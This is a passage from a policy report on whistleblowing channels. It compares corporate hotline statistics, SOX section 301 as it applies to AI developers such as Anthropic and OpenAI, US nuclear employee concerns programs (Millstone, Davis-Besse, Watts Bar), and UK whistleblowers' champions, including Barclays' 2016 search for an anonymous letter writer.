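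Anonymous reports probably fare worse partly because investigators can't ask enough questions. In the median organization, only 31 percent of anonymous reporters logged back in after filing, so most questions sent to them through the system presumably went unread. This would be a serious weakness for a report as technical as one about a skipped model evaluation. Slowness would be another, since the median case took 28 days to close, up from 21 the year before, and the engineer in the hypothetical example had six days until the release.

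The low rate for retaliation complaints is hard to interpret. Retaliation may be rarer than people think, or employees may mistake ordinary criticism for punishment, but the company is also judging its own conduct in these cases. NAVEX warns boards that a small number of retaliation complaints does not necessarily mean that retaliation is rare.

The fraud examiners' study collected investigators' accounts of 2,402 completed fraud cases from 143 countries and territories, including how each fraud was discovered. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips. In the United States and Canada, tips uncovered 36 percent of frauds. Organizations with a hotline or similar mechanism lost a median of $100,000 per fraud and took 11 months to detect it, compared with $150,000 and 17 months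 for organizations without one.

ACFE asked each investigator for the largest case they had handled in a period of less than two years, and counted only cases in which the investigator was reasonably sure who committed the fraud. The figures exclude undetected frauds. Organizations with hotlines also tend to have other controls, so hotlines may explain only part of the difference in losses. The finding on tips is better supported, because tips have been the most common method of detection in all 14 editions since 1996.

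### What a lab of 5,000 people should expect

By this benchmark, a hotline at an AI developer with 5,000 employees would receive roughly 83 reports a year at 1.65 per 100 employees, or about 60 at the public company rate. The table breaks these totals down by category, using each category's share of all reports in the database.

| Kind of report | Share of all reports | Per year at 1.65 per 100 | Per year at 1.19 per 100 |
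|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 100% | 83 | 60 |
| Workplace conduct, such as harassment or incivility | 47.8% | 39 | 28 |
| Health and safety at work | 6.6% | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| Accounting, auditing and financial reporting | 2.28% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Retaliation | 1.2% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Product quality and safety | 0.69% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The last category is the closest to model safety, since it covers claims that a product is unsafe for its intended use or puts others at risk. The lab would expect about one such report every two years. If reports arrive independently, the chance of receiving none in a given year is e^−0.57, or about 57 percent. At the public company rate, it is 66 percent. A board therefore could not tell from a year without safety reports whether the hotline was working.

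The estimate is crude because retailers and hospitals dominate the database, and most of their staff never work on product safety, which is the main job of many people at an AI developer. The shares also reflect the largest customers. In the typical organization that gets such reports, product safety makes up 1.85 percent of the total, which would mean one or two a year at the lab. If staff there reported product dangers at ten times the database's rate, the lab would expect four to six reports a year. The chance of a year with none would then be at most 2 percent, so receiving none would be a strong sign that something was wrong.

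Accounting complaints, the only kind that section 301 requires companies to take, make up about one in 44 hotline reports. Companies have let the channel grow far beyond what the law requires, presumably because a single hotline is simpler to run and advertise. Where staff rarely use the hotline, though, accounting complaints make up a much larger share, and NAVEX wonders how those organizations explain to staff what the hotline is for. An engineer who has seen it described only as a place to report fraud may not think to use it when someone skips a safety test.

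### Why more reports can be a good sign

The number of reports depends on both how much goes wrong and how willing people are to report it, though executives tend to worry when it rises. Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents of misconduct in a year. At the first, staff report 40, and managers deal with most of them before they grow. At the second, staff report ten. The first company's figures look four times worse, although it knows far more about its problems.

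A study by Stephen Stubben of the University of Utah and Kyle Welch of George Washington University, which AIWI cited in its campaign, linked more internal reports with fewer lawsuits. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of a company's reporting system, roughly the gap between an average company and one with a fairly busy system, was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending material lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4 percent less in settlements.

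The study's data came from NAVEX, so the companies were all customers of one vendor. Companies with decent managers might also have more reports and fewer lawsuits without the hotline causing either. The study also offers little evidence about AI safety, because lawsuits and fines tend to follow harms that have already happened and can be traced to a company. A developer could skip tests for years before any harm occurred or could be traced to it.

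A count can also be low because the hotline doesn't work. For the 2020 paper *Paper Versus Practice*, Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School sent inquiries about possible misconduct to the hotlines of about 250 companies. At roughly a fifth of them, he ran into obstacles such as disconnected phone numbers and bounced emails. A hesitant employee who ran into one of these obstacles would probably not have tried again.

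Soltes tested whether a report got through and how the company replied, but he could not test whether a real employee would have been protected. His method is still cheap enough for any audit committee to copy, though Section 301 does not itself require the committee to test its own hotline. A director at an AI company could submit an invented safety concern once a year, note who handled it and see whether it reached the board in recognizable form.

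### The ethics line at Wells Fargo

Employees at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, had a working phone line for complaints and a published promise that the bank would not retaliate. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to federal regulators and the city and county of Los Angeles because staff under pressure to meet sales targets had opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over the practice.

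Some former employees then said they had lost their jobs for reporting false accounts. Bill Bado, a banker in Pennsylvania, told CNNMoney that he had refused to open false accounts, called the ethics line and emailed human resources in 2013. The bank dismissed him eight days after the email, citing lateness. A former human resources official told CNNMoney that after people called the line, the bank watched them for small faults, such as arriving a few minutes late, that would justify dismissing them.

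The government upheld at least one complaint from an employee who had called the line. In April 2017 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that handles retaliation complaints under section 806, ordered the bank to reinstate a former manager in the Los Angeles area and pay him about $5.4 million. He had reported suspected fraud by two bankers to his superiors and the ethics line, and had lost his job in 2010, nearly seven years before the order. The bank disputed the findings and asked for a hearing.

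It is less clear how common this was. Tim Sloan, who became chief executive after the scandal, acknowledged in January 2017 that a review had found signs of possible retaliation in some cases. The bank's independent directors did not identify a pattern of retaliation in the report they published that April, but they relied on a limited review of completed cases. Employers also dismiss people for actual lateness, and outsiders can't easily tell when it is an excuse.

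The directors were also badly informed. According to their own report, management told the board's risk committee in May 2015 that the bank had dismissed 230 people over sales practices. The directors learned of about 5,300 dismissals from the settlement more than a year later. Having heard only the smaller number, they had little reason to ask what callers to the ethics line had been saying.

Section 301 would not have guaranteed that Wells Fargo's directors learned of the false accounts, because the accounts had little effect on the bank's books. The bank refunded about $2.6 million in fees, a trivial sum compared with its profits. The fraud was against customers and grew out of sales targets, so complaints about it looked like personnel matters. A safety concern at an AI company would be similarly hard to classify as an accounting complaint.

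### What a listing changes for Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI has not listed, though The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that it may do so as early as 2027. Section 301 therefore applies to Anthropic but not yet to OpenAI. It has applied to Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, for years.

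Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because its seven cofounders hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote. Controlled companies can skip some governance requirements, such as a majority of independent directors, but they still need an independent audit committee. A newly listed company must have one independent committee member at listing, a majority within 90 days and all of them within a year, but it gets no such grace period for the complaint procedures.

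For an accountant at Anthropic, the audit committee channel would be better than anything the company offers its safety staff, whose reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer could still go to the chief executive. No executive could sit on the audit committee after the company's first year as a listed company. An employee who suspects that the company has misstated its computing costs could therefore complain to a legally independent body, while a colleague who suspects that it has skipped a test for biological weapons would have only the company's promise.

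Anthropic's listing puts less outside pressure on its directors than a listing usually does. Shareholders of an ordinary listed company can vote out an audit committee that ignored a serious complaint. The Tech Portal notes that Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. If the committee failed, it would be up to the trustees to act, and section 301 doesn't require anyone to tell them about the failure.

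OpenAI already has an Audit Committee, but its policy does not require the company to notify the committee of misconduct. If OpenAI listed its shares, the committee would have to set up the procedure for accounting complaints itself. Compliance staff could probably keep sorting reports if the committee agreed, because the act sets few rules for handling them. The Safety and Security Committee would gain no new duties, because section 301 covers only audit committees.

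### Why model safety stays outside

A skipped model test is not in itself a matter of accounting, accounting controls or auditing, but it can lead to one. A company's accounts would be wrong if it hid a probable legal liability for damage a model had already caused, or if it recorded safety spending that never took place. In both cases the accounting complaint comes after the safety failure, sometimes long after, and it concerns the money.

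The sums at stake are also too small for an auditor to consider material until something goes badly wrong. SB 53's maximum penalty for one breach of a safety framework is $1 million, about 0.006 percent of Anthropic's $16.96 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The complaint procedure that section 301 requires is for accounting and auditing, even when the possible harm is catastrophic. Anthropic's filing for investors warns that damages from a catastrophe could be too large for the company to insure against, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. It also warns that Anthropic's models may act in unintended or misaligned ways. An employee who knows that such a warning is misleading may have a claim under section 806, but a misleading warning is a disclosure problem, which the section 301 procedure doesn't have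 to cover.

At long-listed companies, the required audit committee procedures for accounting complaints have done little to create a similar route for safety concerns. Microsoft was already required to have such a procedure when Shane Jones ended up writing to its board on his own, and Meta's description of its planned channel for AI staff does not mention the board.

A board can voluntarily extend the procedure to other subjects, since nothing in section 301 prevents an audit committee, or a safety committee working alongside it, from taking such complaints. Based on the benchmark figures, directors could probably manage the volume of product safety reports, despite the usual objection that they would be overwhelmed. Even at ten times the usual rate, a lab of 5,000 people would produce about six such reports a year, which a director could read in full in an afternoon.

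## Employee concerns programs in the US nuclear industry

Nuclear plants have channels for concerns about technical safety, which section 301 does not cover. David Robinson used the plants as his model when he urged AI companies to add layers of backup. A worker at a US plant can take a concern to a supervisor, the plant's corrective action program, an employee concerns program, or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Federal law forbids retaliation against workers who use any of these. But no general rule requires an operator to have a concerns program, and the programs that exist usually report to management.

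### Four routes for one concern

Suppose a technician finds that a colleague signed off on a monthly emergency cooling pump test that nobody ran. If she tells her supervisor, he may have the test run the same afternoon.

Any nuclear plant worker can also report a problem, however minor, in the corrective action program, the plant's system for recording faults and tracking repairs. A screening group ranks the entries by their importance to safety. Filing an entry is routine, so it does not mark the worker as a complainer.

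A nuclear plant worker who suspects that her supervisor told a colleague to skip a test may prefer to report it to the employee concerns program, the operator's in-house office for safety concerns that staff do not want to take to their supervisors. The program's investigators look into the concern, try to protect her identity and tell her what they found. She can also report it at any time to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which calls such reports allegations.

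| Route | Who receives the report | Who can stop or delay it | Must the operator provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The worker's manager | Anyone in the management line | No specific rule |
| Corrective action program | Plant staff who screen entries | The screeners, by ranking it too low, or the team that closes it with a narrow fix | Yes |
| Employee concerns program | A company office outside the worker's own management line | The program's staff and the executive they answer to | No, unless the NRC orders it |
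| Allegation to the NRC | NRC staff | NRC staff, who sometimes pass a concern to the operator for a response | The NRC runs it, and the operator must not punish its use |

Appendix B of the NRC's reactor regulations requires operators to promptly identify and correct conditions that harm quality, and to report significant ones to the appropriate level of management. It also requires that quality assurance staff have enough independence from cost and schedule. The head of evaluations at the hypothetical AI company, who had a dozen release items to close, did not have this independence.

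### What the law requires and what the NRC expects

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, one of two provisions that forbid retaliation, bars employers from firing or otherwise discriminating against staff for protected activities. It is codified in the U.S. Code under *Employee protection*. Congress added it in 1978, according to a later NRC reminder to operators, and originally numbered it section 210. A worker has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order reinstatement and back pay.

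The other provision is the NRC's own regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, which applies to companies that hold or seek an NRC license and to their contractors. Discrimination under the rule includes dismissal and other actions affecting pay or conditions (*Employee protection*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The NRC can fine a company that breaks the rule, or suspend or revoke its license, but workers have to go to the Department of Labor for a personal remedy.

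Staff do not have to contact the NRC to gain protection. The NRC's *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations* summarizes a 1986 letter to the utility Duke Power, in which the agency took the view that purely internal reports of safety problems are protected. A federal appeals court had ruled the other way in 1984, and Congress settled the question in 1992 by amending the statute to cover reports to the employer. A letter from a plant engineer to a director is very likely a report to her employer, so her protection would be less open to dispute than that of the researcher in San Francisco.

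The NRC's rule protects employees only if their report concerns nuclear safety requirements, and an employer may still dismiss a whistleblower for unrelated reasons. The rule also forbids employment agreements that discourage staff from going to the NRC. The OpenAI whistleblowers said their agreements required departing staff to get the company's consent before talking to regulators, a requirement that a nuclear operator could not lawfully impose.

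The NRC's guidance goes further, but it describes what the agency expects. *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns*, a 1996 NRC policy statement, asked every licensee to maintain a safety conscious work environment, meaning one where staff raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. It suggested several alternatives to raising concerns through line management, including an ombudsman or an employee concerns program, but did not require any of them. Industry commenters had called the draft too prescriptive, and some had questioned whether concerns programs were needed.

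In its *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005), the NRC kept its position that such an environment is "expected, although not required by regulation". The guidance lists practices that had worked at some plants, and the agency told its inspectors not to use the list to judge operators.

NRC staff and an advocacy group both tried to make the expectations binding. After the 1996 statement, the staff drafted a standardized approach, with warning indicators and remedies that the Commission could impose on an operator whose staff were afraid to speak up. They also offered wording for a possible rule, but no rule followed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, the advocacy group, petitioned in 1999 for mandatory training of supervisors on employee protection, according to the NRC's *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns*.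 The NRC denied the petition in 2004.

No rule requires a concerns program, so none specifies its reporting line. The 2005 guidance suggests regular feedback to senior management on the status of concerns but does not mention the board. Program managers commonly report to the executive in charge of the site or to a corporate nuclear executive. These executives rank above most supervisors, but people at their level also decide how long a reactor stays shut for repairs, which limits the program's independence. Workers' right to go to the NRC partly makes up for this.

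### Millstone

The NRC has required independent oversight of a concerns program when it lost confidence in an operator. The best-known case is Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut that Northeast Utilities owned.

In 1992 George Galatis, a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, found that crews refueling Unit 1 of the company's Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut were moving all of its fuel into the storage pool, too soon after shutdown. The plant's safety analysis assumed that they would normally move only part of the fuel. If the pool's cooling had failed, the water could have overheated. Galatis raised this with his managers for many months, but they denied the problem and delayed, and he eventually went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In August 1995 he and an activist group formally petitioned the agency to act.

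The NRC's inspector general found that agency staff had known about the fuel transfers for years without stopping them. Galatis had been right about the breach, and the NRC responded partly by amending the license in November 1995 to allow full transfers. Anthropic similarly extended a testing interval that its teams had missed.

Time magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996. Galatis told its reporter that he had suffered subtle harassment and retaliation after he persisted. By then the investigation had expanded from the fuel pool to whether the plant matched its design documents. Unit 1 had closed for refueling in November 1995 and never ran again. Units 2 and 3 closed in early 1996 and needed NRC approval to restart.

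Millstone already had an internal program for nuclear safety concerns. An NRC group reviewing how the plant's operator treated employees found that the program was ineffective and that the company solved problems poorly, was reluctant to admit mistakes and was insensitive to people who complained. In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to write a plan for handling concerns and preventing retaliation, and to hire an independent third party, subject to NRC approval, to oversee it. The company hired Little Harbor Consultants, which reported its findings to both the NRC and management.

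The hard part was deciding when staff were willing to speak. The company proposed roughly four tests, and the NRC and Little Harbor judged its progress against them:

- Employees were willing to raise concerns.
- Line managers dealt with those concerns effectively.
- The concerns program worked for people who did not want to use their managers.
- Management could recognize and correct trouble spots, including retaliation.

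Little Harbor's consultants interviewed staff in several rounds and asked each group similar questions to see whether answers improved. The company ran surveys and tracked figures such as the number of concerns that reached the program compared with the number that went to the NRC. The NRC later recommended similar indicators to the whole industry in its 2005 guidance, including the share of anonymous concerns and the age of unresolved ones, but warned that none is sufficient alone.

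Comparing internal concerns with outside allegations is especially useful because it helps a board interpret a low number of internal concerns. If 60 workers go to the internal program in a year and five go to the NRC, staff probably trust the program, and if those numbers are reversed, they probably don't. When both numbers are low, the board still needs interviews or a survey.

The NRC allowed Unit 3 to restart in June 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, when it also lifted the oversight order. The company had been unable to sell power from any of the site's three reactors for more than two years, and one condition for restarting was that its staff felt able to complain. Few other boards have had a comparable financial reason to care about a concerns program.

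### Davis-Besse

A plant can have an employee concerns program that receives no reports. In March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the reactor vessel's steel lid, which was more than six inches thick. At the bottom of the hole, only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water.

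Signs of the leak had been accumulating for years. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and left deposits on the lid. Rust-colored particles clogged a radiation monitor's filters, which staff had to change far more often than normal. Crews repeatedly cleaned deposits off the air coolers inside the reactor building. During refueling in 2000, staff saw red-brown deposits on the lid but did not remove all of them.

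Staff entered many of these observations in the corrective action program, but they treated each one as a separate maintenance problem and closed it with a narrow fix, such as a new filter or another cleaning. They generally blamed the deposits on leaks from flanges above the lid, which were a familiar problem, and assumed that dry acid on hot steel did little harm. Managers had also repeatedly postponed cutting larger openings that would have let crews inspect and clean the whole lid.

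Davis-Besse had an ombudsman program at the time, so workers could raise concerns without going through their managers, but the program does not appear to have received a warning about the lid. People go to an ombudsman when they believe that something is wrong and that their managers will not listen, and most of those who saw the deposits seem to have thought the problem was understood. FirstEnergy, the operator, later blamed management's focus on production and on doing only the minimum that regulations required. Staff who work under those priorities for long enough may stop noticing the problems they have come to accept.

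The NRC's oversight also failed. In 2001 the agency asked plants with similar nozzles to inspect them by the end of the year, but FirstEnergy persuaded it to let Davis-Besse run until mid-February 2002.

Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer responsible for the reactor cooling system, said that he had pressed managers to let him clean the reactor lid properly and that FirstEnergy dismissed him in 2002 for raising safety concerns. Prosecutors accused him of helping to mislead the NRC about the lid's condition, and a federal jury convicted him in 2008. He may have both pushed for a repair inside the company and signed misleading statements to the NRC, so classifying him only as a whistleblower or only as an offender could leave out part of what he did.

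FirstEnergy replaced the ombudsman with an employee concerns program before the NRC allowed the plant to restart in 2004. The agency also ordered five years of annual independent assessments, which covered corrective action and safety culture as well as the plant's work. The assessments were probably the more relevant remedy. If an AI developer's staff all assume that an old test result still applies, a better hotline would help little, but someone who checks the records for minor faults with a common cause might notice the problem.

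### Chilling-effect letters

The NRC can also act before any accident or proven retaliation. When it concludes that staff at a site are afraid to raise concerns and that the operator needs to correct this, it typically sends a chilling-effect letter, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024. The letter is meant to ensure that the operator is restoring an environment in which people speak up. It carries no fine, but it is normally public, so investors, local officials and the plant's workers can read it.

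In March 2016 the agency sent such a letter to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, about the operations department at its Watts Bar plant. The NRC had found that many of the licensed operators who run the reactor did not feel free to raise concerns, and that managers outside the control room were unduly influencing their decisions. In November 2015, for example, operators went ahead with a startup despite their doubts. The NRC asked TVA to explain how it would repair the working environment. In 2020 the agency proposed a penalty of about $900,000 for violations connected with the startup, including giving inaccurate information to NRC staff.

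Watts Bar had a long history of such trouble. In 1985, while the plant was still under construction, TVA hired an outside firm to interview workers there, who raised thousands of concerns. Asking people individually evidently produced far more concerns than waiting for them to come forward.

Workers at Watts Bar have continued to raise complaints, though in small numbers. The NRC received 11 allegations from them in 2023 and three in 2025. The NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received* shows seven retaliation claims from Watts Bar between January 2022 and June 2026 that were strong enough on their face to investigate. Only the new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had more, with 12.

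Allegations from the Saint Lucie plant in Florida rose from four in 2023 to 20 in 2024. An NRC team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and concluded that senior managers' behavior had created a chilled environment, in which most operators would not take nuclear safety concerns up their chain of command. Inspectors found that staff in other departments felt free to speak up, but most of the 12 people they interviewed there hesitated to use the employee concerns program.

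The NRC sent no chilling-effect letters in 2024, even though it had substantiated a chilled work environment at Saint Lucie. It relied on follow-up inspections instead, and after interviewing 29 people in March 2025 it reported no new safety culture issues. The absence of letters in a given year is therefore weak evidence that no site has a chilled work environment.

### What the allegation figures show

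The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 in 2023. The count covers reactors, other users of nuclear material and their suppliers. From 2020 to 2024, the yearly total ranged from about 170 to 270. One allegation can include several concerns.

Over those five years the agency substantiated about 22 percent of concerns about reactors and 47 percent of those about other nuclear materials. In 2024 the shares were 18 and 39 percent, with some cases still open. The reactor share is well below the 44 percent that NAVEX reports for company hotlines. This may be partly because so many of the concerns reactor workers report to the NRC involve fear and retaliation, which are difficult to prove.

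Discrimination was the largest category of reactor concern in 2024. Only 41 percent of these claims met the initial test for an investigation, which requires facts suggesting that the employer knew of a protected report and punished the worker at least partly for making it. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any discrimination claim from 2024, though most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Of the claims that passed the test and had closed, workers withdrew 83 percent before the agency reached a conclusion.

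The NRC also offers mediation before it investigates. It made 18 offers in 2024, and eight led to an agreement to mediate. Historically, about half of mediated cases have settled. A settlement may help the worker sooner than an investigation, which can take a year, but the NRC then drops the matter, so nobody determines whether the employer broke the rule.

These counts can still be valuable because the NRC collects them in the same way for every site:

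| Site | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millstone | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Watts Bar | 6 | 7 | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| Saint Lucie | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Quad Cities | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Vogtle, new reactors | 24 | 38 | 28 | 5 | 4 |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received a median of three allegations per operating site in 2024. It looks more closely at a two-reactor site when the number exceeds three times the median, or nine that year. Saint Lucie and Quad Cities, in Illinois, both exceeded that threshold. The increase at Saint Lucie pointed to a real problem, but inspectors who spoke to 179 people at Quad Cities found the work environment there adequate. Vogtle's early figures were high while workers were building and starting up the new reactors, and they fell as that work finished.

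The rate gives a rough idea of how many allegations an outside regulator might receive from an AI developer's staff. If a typical site has about 900 workers, three allegations a year is one for every 300 workers. At that rate, a lab's 5,000 staff would send the regulator about 17 allegations a year, compared with the 83 internal reports of all kinds expected from the hotline benchmark.

### The NRC overhaul of 2025 and 2026

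In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to reorganize so that it could process license applications faster. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the order also called for a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations. The ban on retaliation, Section 50.7, was still in the regulations in July 2026, according to the eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*. The NRC's new Part 53, a licensing framework that can cover advanced reactors, has its own employee protection section in the Code of Federal Regulations, and in March the agency extended a related rule to cover work under that part. In December 2025, an NRC web page still directed operators to the 2005 guidance.

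The NRC offices that handle allegations have changed much more. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission’s Strategic Direction* (2026) describes a plan to end the Office of Enforcement as a separate body by midsummer. Its enforcement and allegations staff were to move into the office that oversees nuclear materials or a new office under a chief reactor inspector. A new division was to take over the work of the Office of Investigations, which looks into willful wrongdoing. The NRC acknowledged losing some efficiency without a central enforcement office but expected strong oversight to keep decisions consistent.

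The agency also has fewer people and will spend less time at plants. The NRC had a net loss of roughly 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026, according to a finding by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, cited in Nuclear News' *NRC reviews first 100 days after reorganization*. In March 2026 the Commission voted to scale back its inspection program. That change and others made or proposed cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, which justifies the cut by the improved performance of operating reactors.

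In a smaller change, the Commission approved labeling inspection findings by broad area only, as Safford (2026) informed staff in *Staff Requirements*. The safety conscious work environment is one such area in the NRC's list of safety culture components, so inspectors could still use that label, but not a finer one that distinguished a general reluctance to speak up from a failure to prevent retaliation.

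None of this shows that workers have become less willing to contact the NRC, and most of the changes are too recent to appear in its published trends. The risk is that the agency will be slower to find out when a plant's staff are afraid. At Saint Lucie, finding this out took 75 interviews in one department. The rules may also change again, since the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight regulations in September (Goldberg, 2026, *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*).

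### What an AI developer could copy without a regulator

Much of the system works only because nuclear operators need a license. The NRC kept Millstone's reactors shut until it was satisfied that staff would raise safety concerns, and no US agency has that power over an AI model. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can only seek penalties after a breach. The NRC also stations inspectors at plants, so workers can talk to them in person with legal protection. AI staff who talk to an outside evaluator such as METR have no comparable protection.

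Consistent counts also depend on one body receiving all the reports. Saint Lucie stood out because the NRC could compare its 20 allegations with a national median, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each see only their own figures.

Other features need only a decision by the company or its board. A developer could open a corrective action system to all technical staff, so that a missed evaluation is routinely logged and given an owner and a deadline. It could extend its protections to contractors, as the NRC requires, and hold exit interviews about safety, which the 2005 guidance recommends to catch concerns that people were uncomfortable raising while employed.

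The NRC's advice on dismissals would be particularly easy for AI companies to adopt. Before a dismissal or demotion, senior managers can check whether the employee has raised a concern, whether the decision-makers knew of it, and whether the punishment matches past practice. If the employee alleges retaliation, the company can keep paying her salary and benefits while someone reviews the case, in what the NRC calls a holding period. Holding periods are voluntary even at nuclear plants, and at an AI company they would have to include continued vesting of shares. The NRC also suggests telling colleagues, as far as privacy allows, why the company acted and that it still wants to hear concerns.

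## Whistleblowers' champions in UK financial firms

Unlike US nuclear operators, which decide for themselves who oversees a concerns program, UK banks and large insurers have each had to make one senior person, the whistleblowers' champion, responsible for their whistleblowing arrangements since March 2016. The requirement comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises their financial soundness. Both acted after a parliamentary commission on banking standards called for change in 2013.

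### The rules in SYSC 18

*SYSC 18 Whistleblowing*, a chapter of the handbook of the UK regulator, the FCA, covers UK banks and other deposit-takers, except small ones, and insurers subject to the Solvency II capital rules. The cutoff for deposit-takers was £250 million in assets when the FCA announced the rules, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA introduces new whistleblowing rules*. Other financial firms may follow the chapter as best practice.

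The FCA's definition of a "reportable concern" includes anything that UK law would protect as a disclosure, any breach of the firm's own policies, and behavior likely to harm the firm's reputation or finances. If an AI company worked under these rules, the engineer's concern about the missed test would count even if only an internal manual required the test. She might still lose at an employment tribunal, which applies the narrower statutory definition. But a firm must take reasonable measures to stop its people from victimizing anyone who raises a reportable concern, so the FCA could act even when a tribunal could not.

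The champion must ensure and oversee the "integrity, independence and effectiveness" of the firm's whistleblowing procedures, including those that protect people from victimization. The FCA says the champion should have enough authority, independence and information to do this, and access to independent legal advice.

The FCA expects firms to choose a non-executive director, a board member who is not part of management, as champion. The chapter does not give a reason, but it is fairly clear. Complaints are often about executives' decisions, and an executive champion would be checking on colleagues or the boss. The expectation is not a rule. A firm with no non-executive directors need not appoint one for the role, and the FCA's *SYSC 18.4 The whistleblowers' champion* lets an insurer appoint either a director or a senior manager.

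Champions need not receive or investigate reports, unlike the Freedom to Speak Up Guardians in the NHS, whom staff approach directly. If a mortgage adviser tells her bank's hotline that her branch is inventing customers' incomes, the compliance team investigates, and the champion may never read her report or learn her name. The champion's job is to find out whether that team can investigate branch managers freely, how long its cases take, and whether people who reported last year have since lost their jobs.

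SYSC 18 also gives firms several duties that produce information for people outside the compliance team:

- The firm must report to its board at least once a year on how well its whistleblowing system works, without exposing individual whistleblowers.
- It must promptly tell the FCA about each case that it fought and lost at an employment tribunal, if the worker won on the ground of retaliation for a protected disclosure.
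- It must tell staff, in the employee handbook, that they can go straight to either regulator without reporting internally first.
- It must state in any settlement agreement that the worker can still make protected disclosures, and it may not ask the worker to declare whether he or she has made one.

The tribunal rule has a gap. If 12 dismissed whistleblowers bring claims against a bank, and the bank settles ten, wins one and loses one, it has to report only the one it lost.

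Sources differ on who has to tell staff about the regulators. A law firm's guide, *Whistleblowing in the financial services sector*, describes this as a duty on firms generally, whereas the handbook's January 2026 text names only the UK branches of overseas banks. UK banks may well tell their staff anyway. Barclays was already doing so in 2016, according to its *General Standard Disclosures*.

### The search for a letter writer at Barclays

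Barclays appointed Mike Ashley, a non-executive director who chaired the board's audit committee, as its whistleblowers' champion in March 2016. The bank had a dedicated whistleblowing team with staff in five cities. It had given away coffee mugs with a whistle and the hotline number on them, according to BloombergQuint's *Staley's Whistle-Blower Hunt Places His Barclays Tenure at Risk* (2017).

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2018) sets out what happened that summer. On June 21, a director received an anonymous letter from someone claiming to represent a long-term shareholder. The writer raised personal concerns about a senior employee Barclays had recently hired, and about how Jes Staley, the chief executive, had dealt with those concerns at a previous employer. The letter reached the compliance department the same day, and the whistleblowing team opened a case. Within two days, Staley had a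 copy, although the letter was partly about him. A second letter, apparently from a group of Barclays employees, made similar allegations.

On June 28, Staley asked the bank's security department to find out who had written the first letter. He thought a former colleague outside the bank had written it out of malice, and he feared that the letters would make it harder to recruit senior people. The next day, the heads of compliance, legal and human resources advised him not to try. He accepted this, and the whistleblowing team told the security department to stop.

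On July 8, the compliance department told Staley that the allegations about recruitment appeared unsubstantiated. He took this to mean the letter no longer counted as a whistleblowing case. He did not check, and three days later he told the security department that he had clearance to resume.

A US law enforcement agency helped with the search, according to Barclays (2017). By July 27, Staley knew when and where the author had bought the postage and how much it had cost. The next day he attended a board meeting that covered how the whistleblowing policy applied to anonymous letters. Security staff then tried and failed to get video footage of the purchase, and the search ended in early August without identifying the author.

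In early 2017, an employee raised a concern about matters that included the bank's whistleblowing procedures, which is how the board learned that the chief executive had interfered with the channel.

### What the champion's role did and did not prevent

The whistleblowing team did much of its job properly. It logged and investigated both letters and helped to stop the first search within a day. It also treated the first letter as a whistleblowing case, although the bank's policy then covered only employees and the author claimed to be a shareholder. Compliance found the allegations unsubstantiated, and the FCA took no view on whether they were accurate.

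Having a champion did not stop the second search. The FCA's notice does not record anyone telling Ashley, the champion, about either search, though several of the bank's most senior executives knew by June 29 that Staley had wanted to trace the author. If Barclays had required them to tell Ashley immediately, he could have warned Staley and the security department himself.

Barclays already had a suitable rule that allowed staff to identify an anonymous whistleblower only if the whistleblowing team found the allegations false and malicious. In practice, the compliance department made that decision. But the security department accepted the chief executive's word that he had clearance. The whistleblowing team had told the security department less than two weeks earlier to stop trying to identify the whistleblower, and a call to that team would have shown that he was mistaken.

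On July 5, the whistleblowing team sent Staley the Whistleblowers' Champion Monthly Report, even though he was a subject of the complaint. The report briefly described the two cases about the letters without naming who wrote them, but it showed that the investigation was open.

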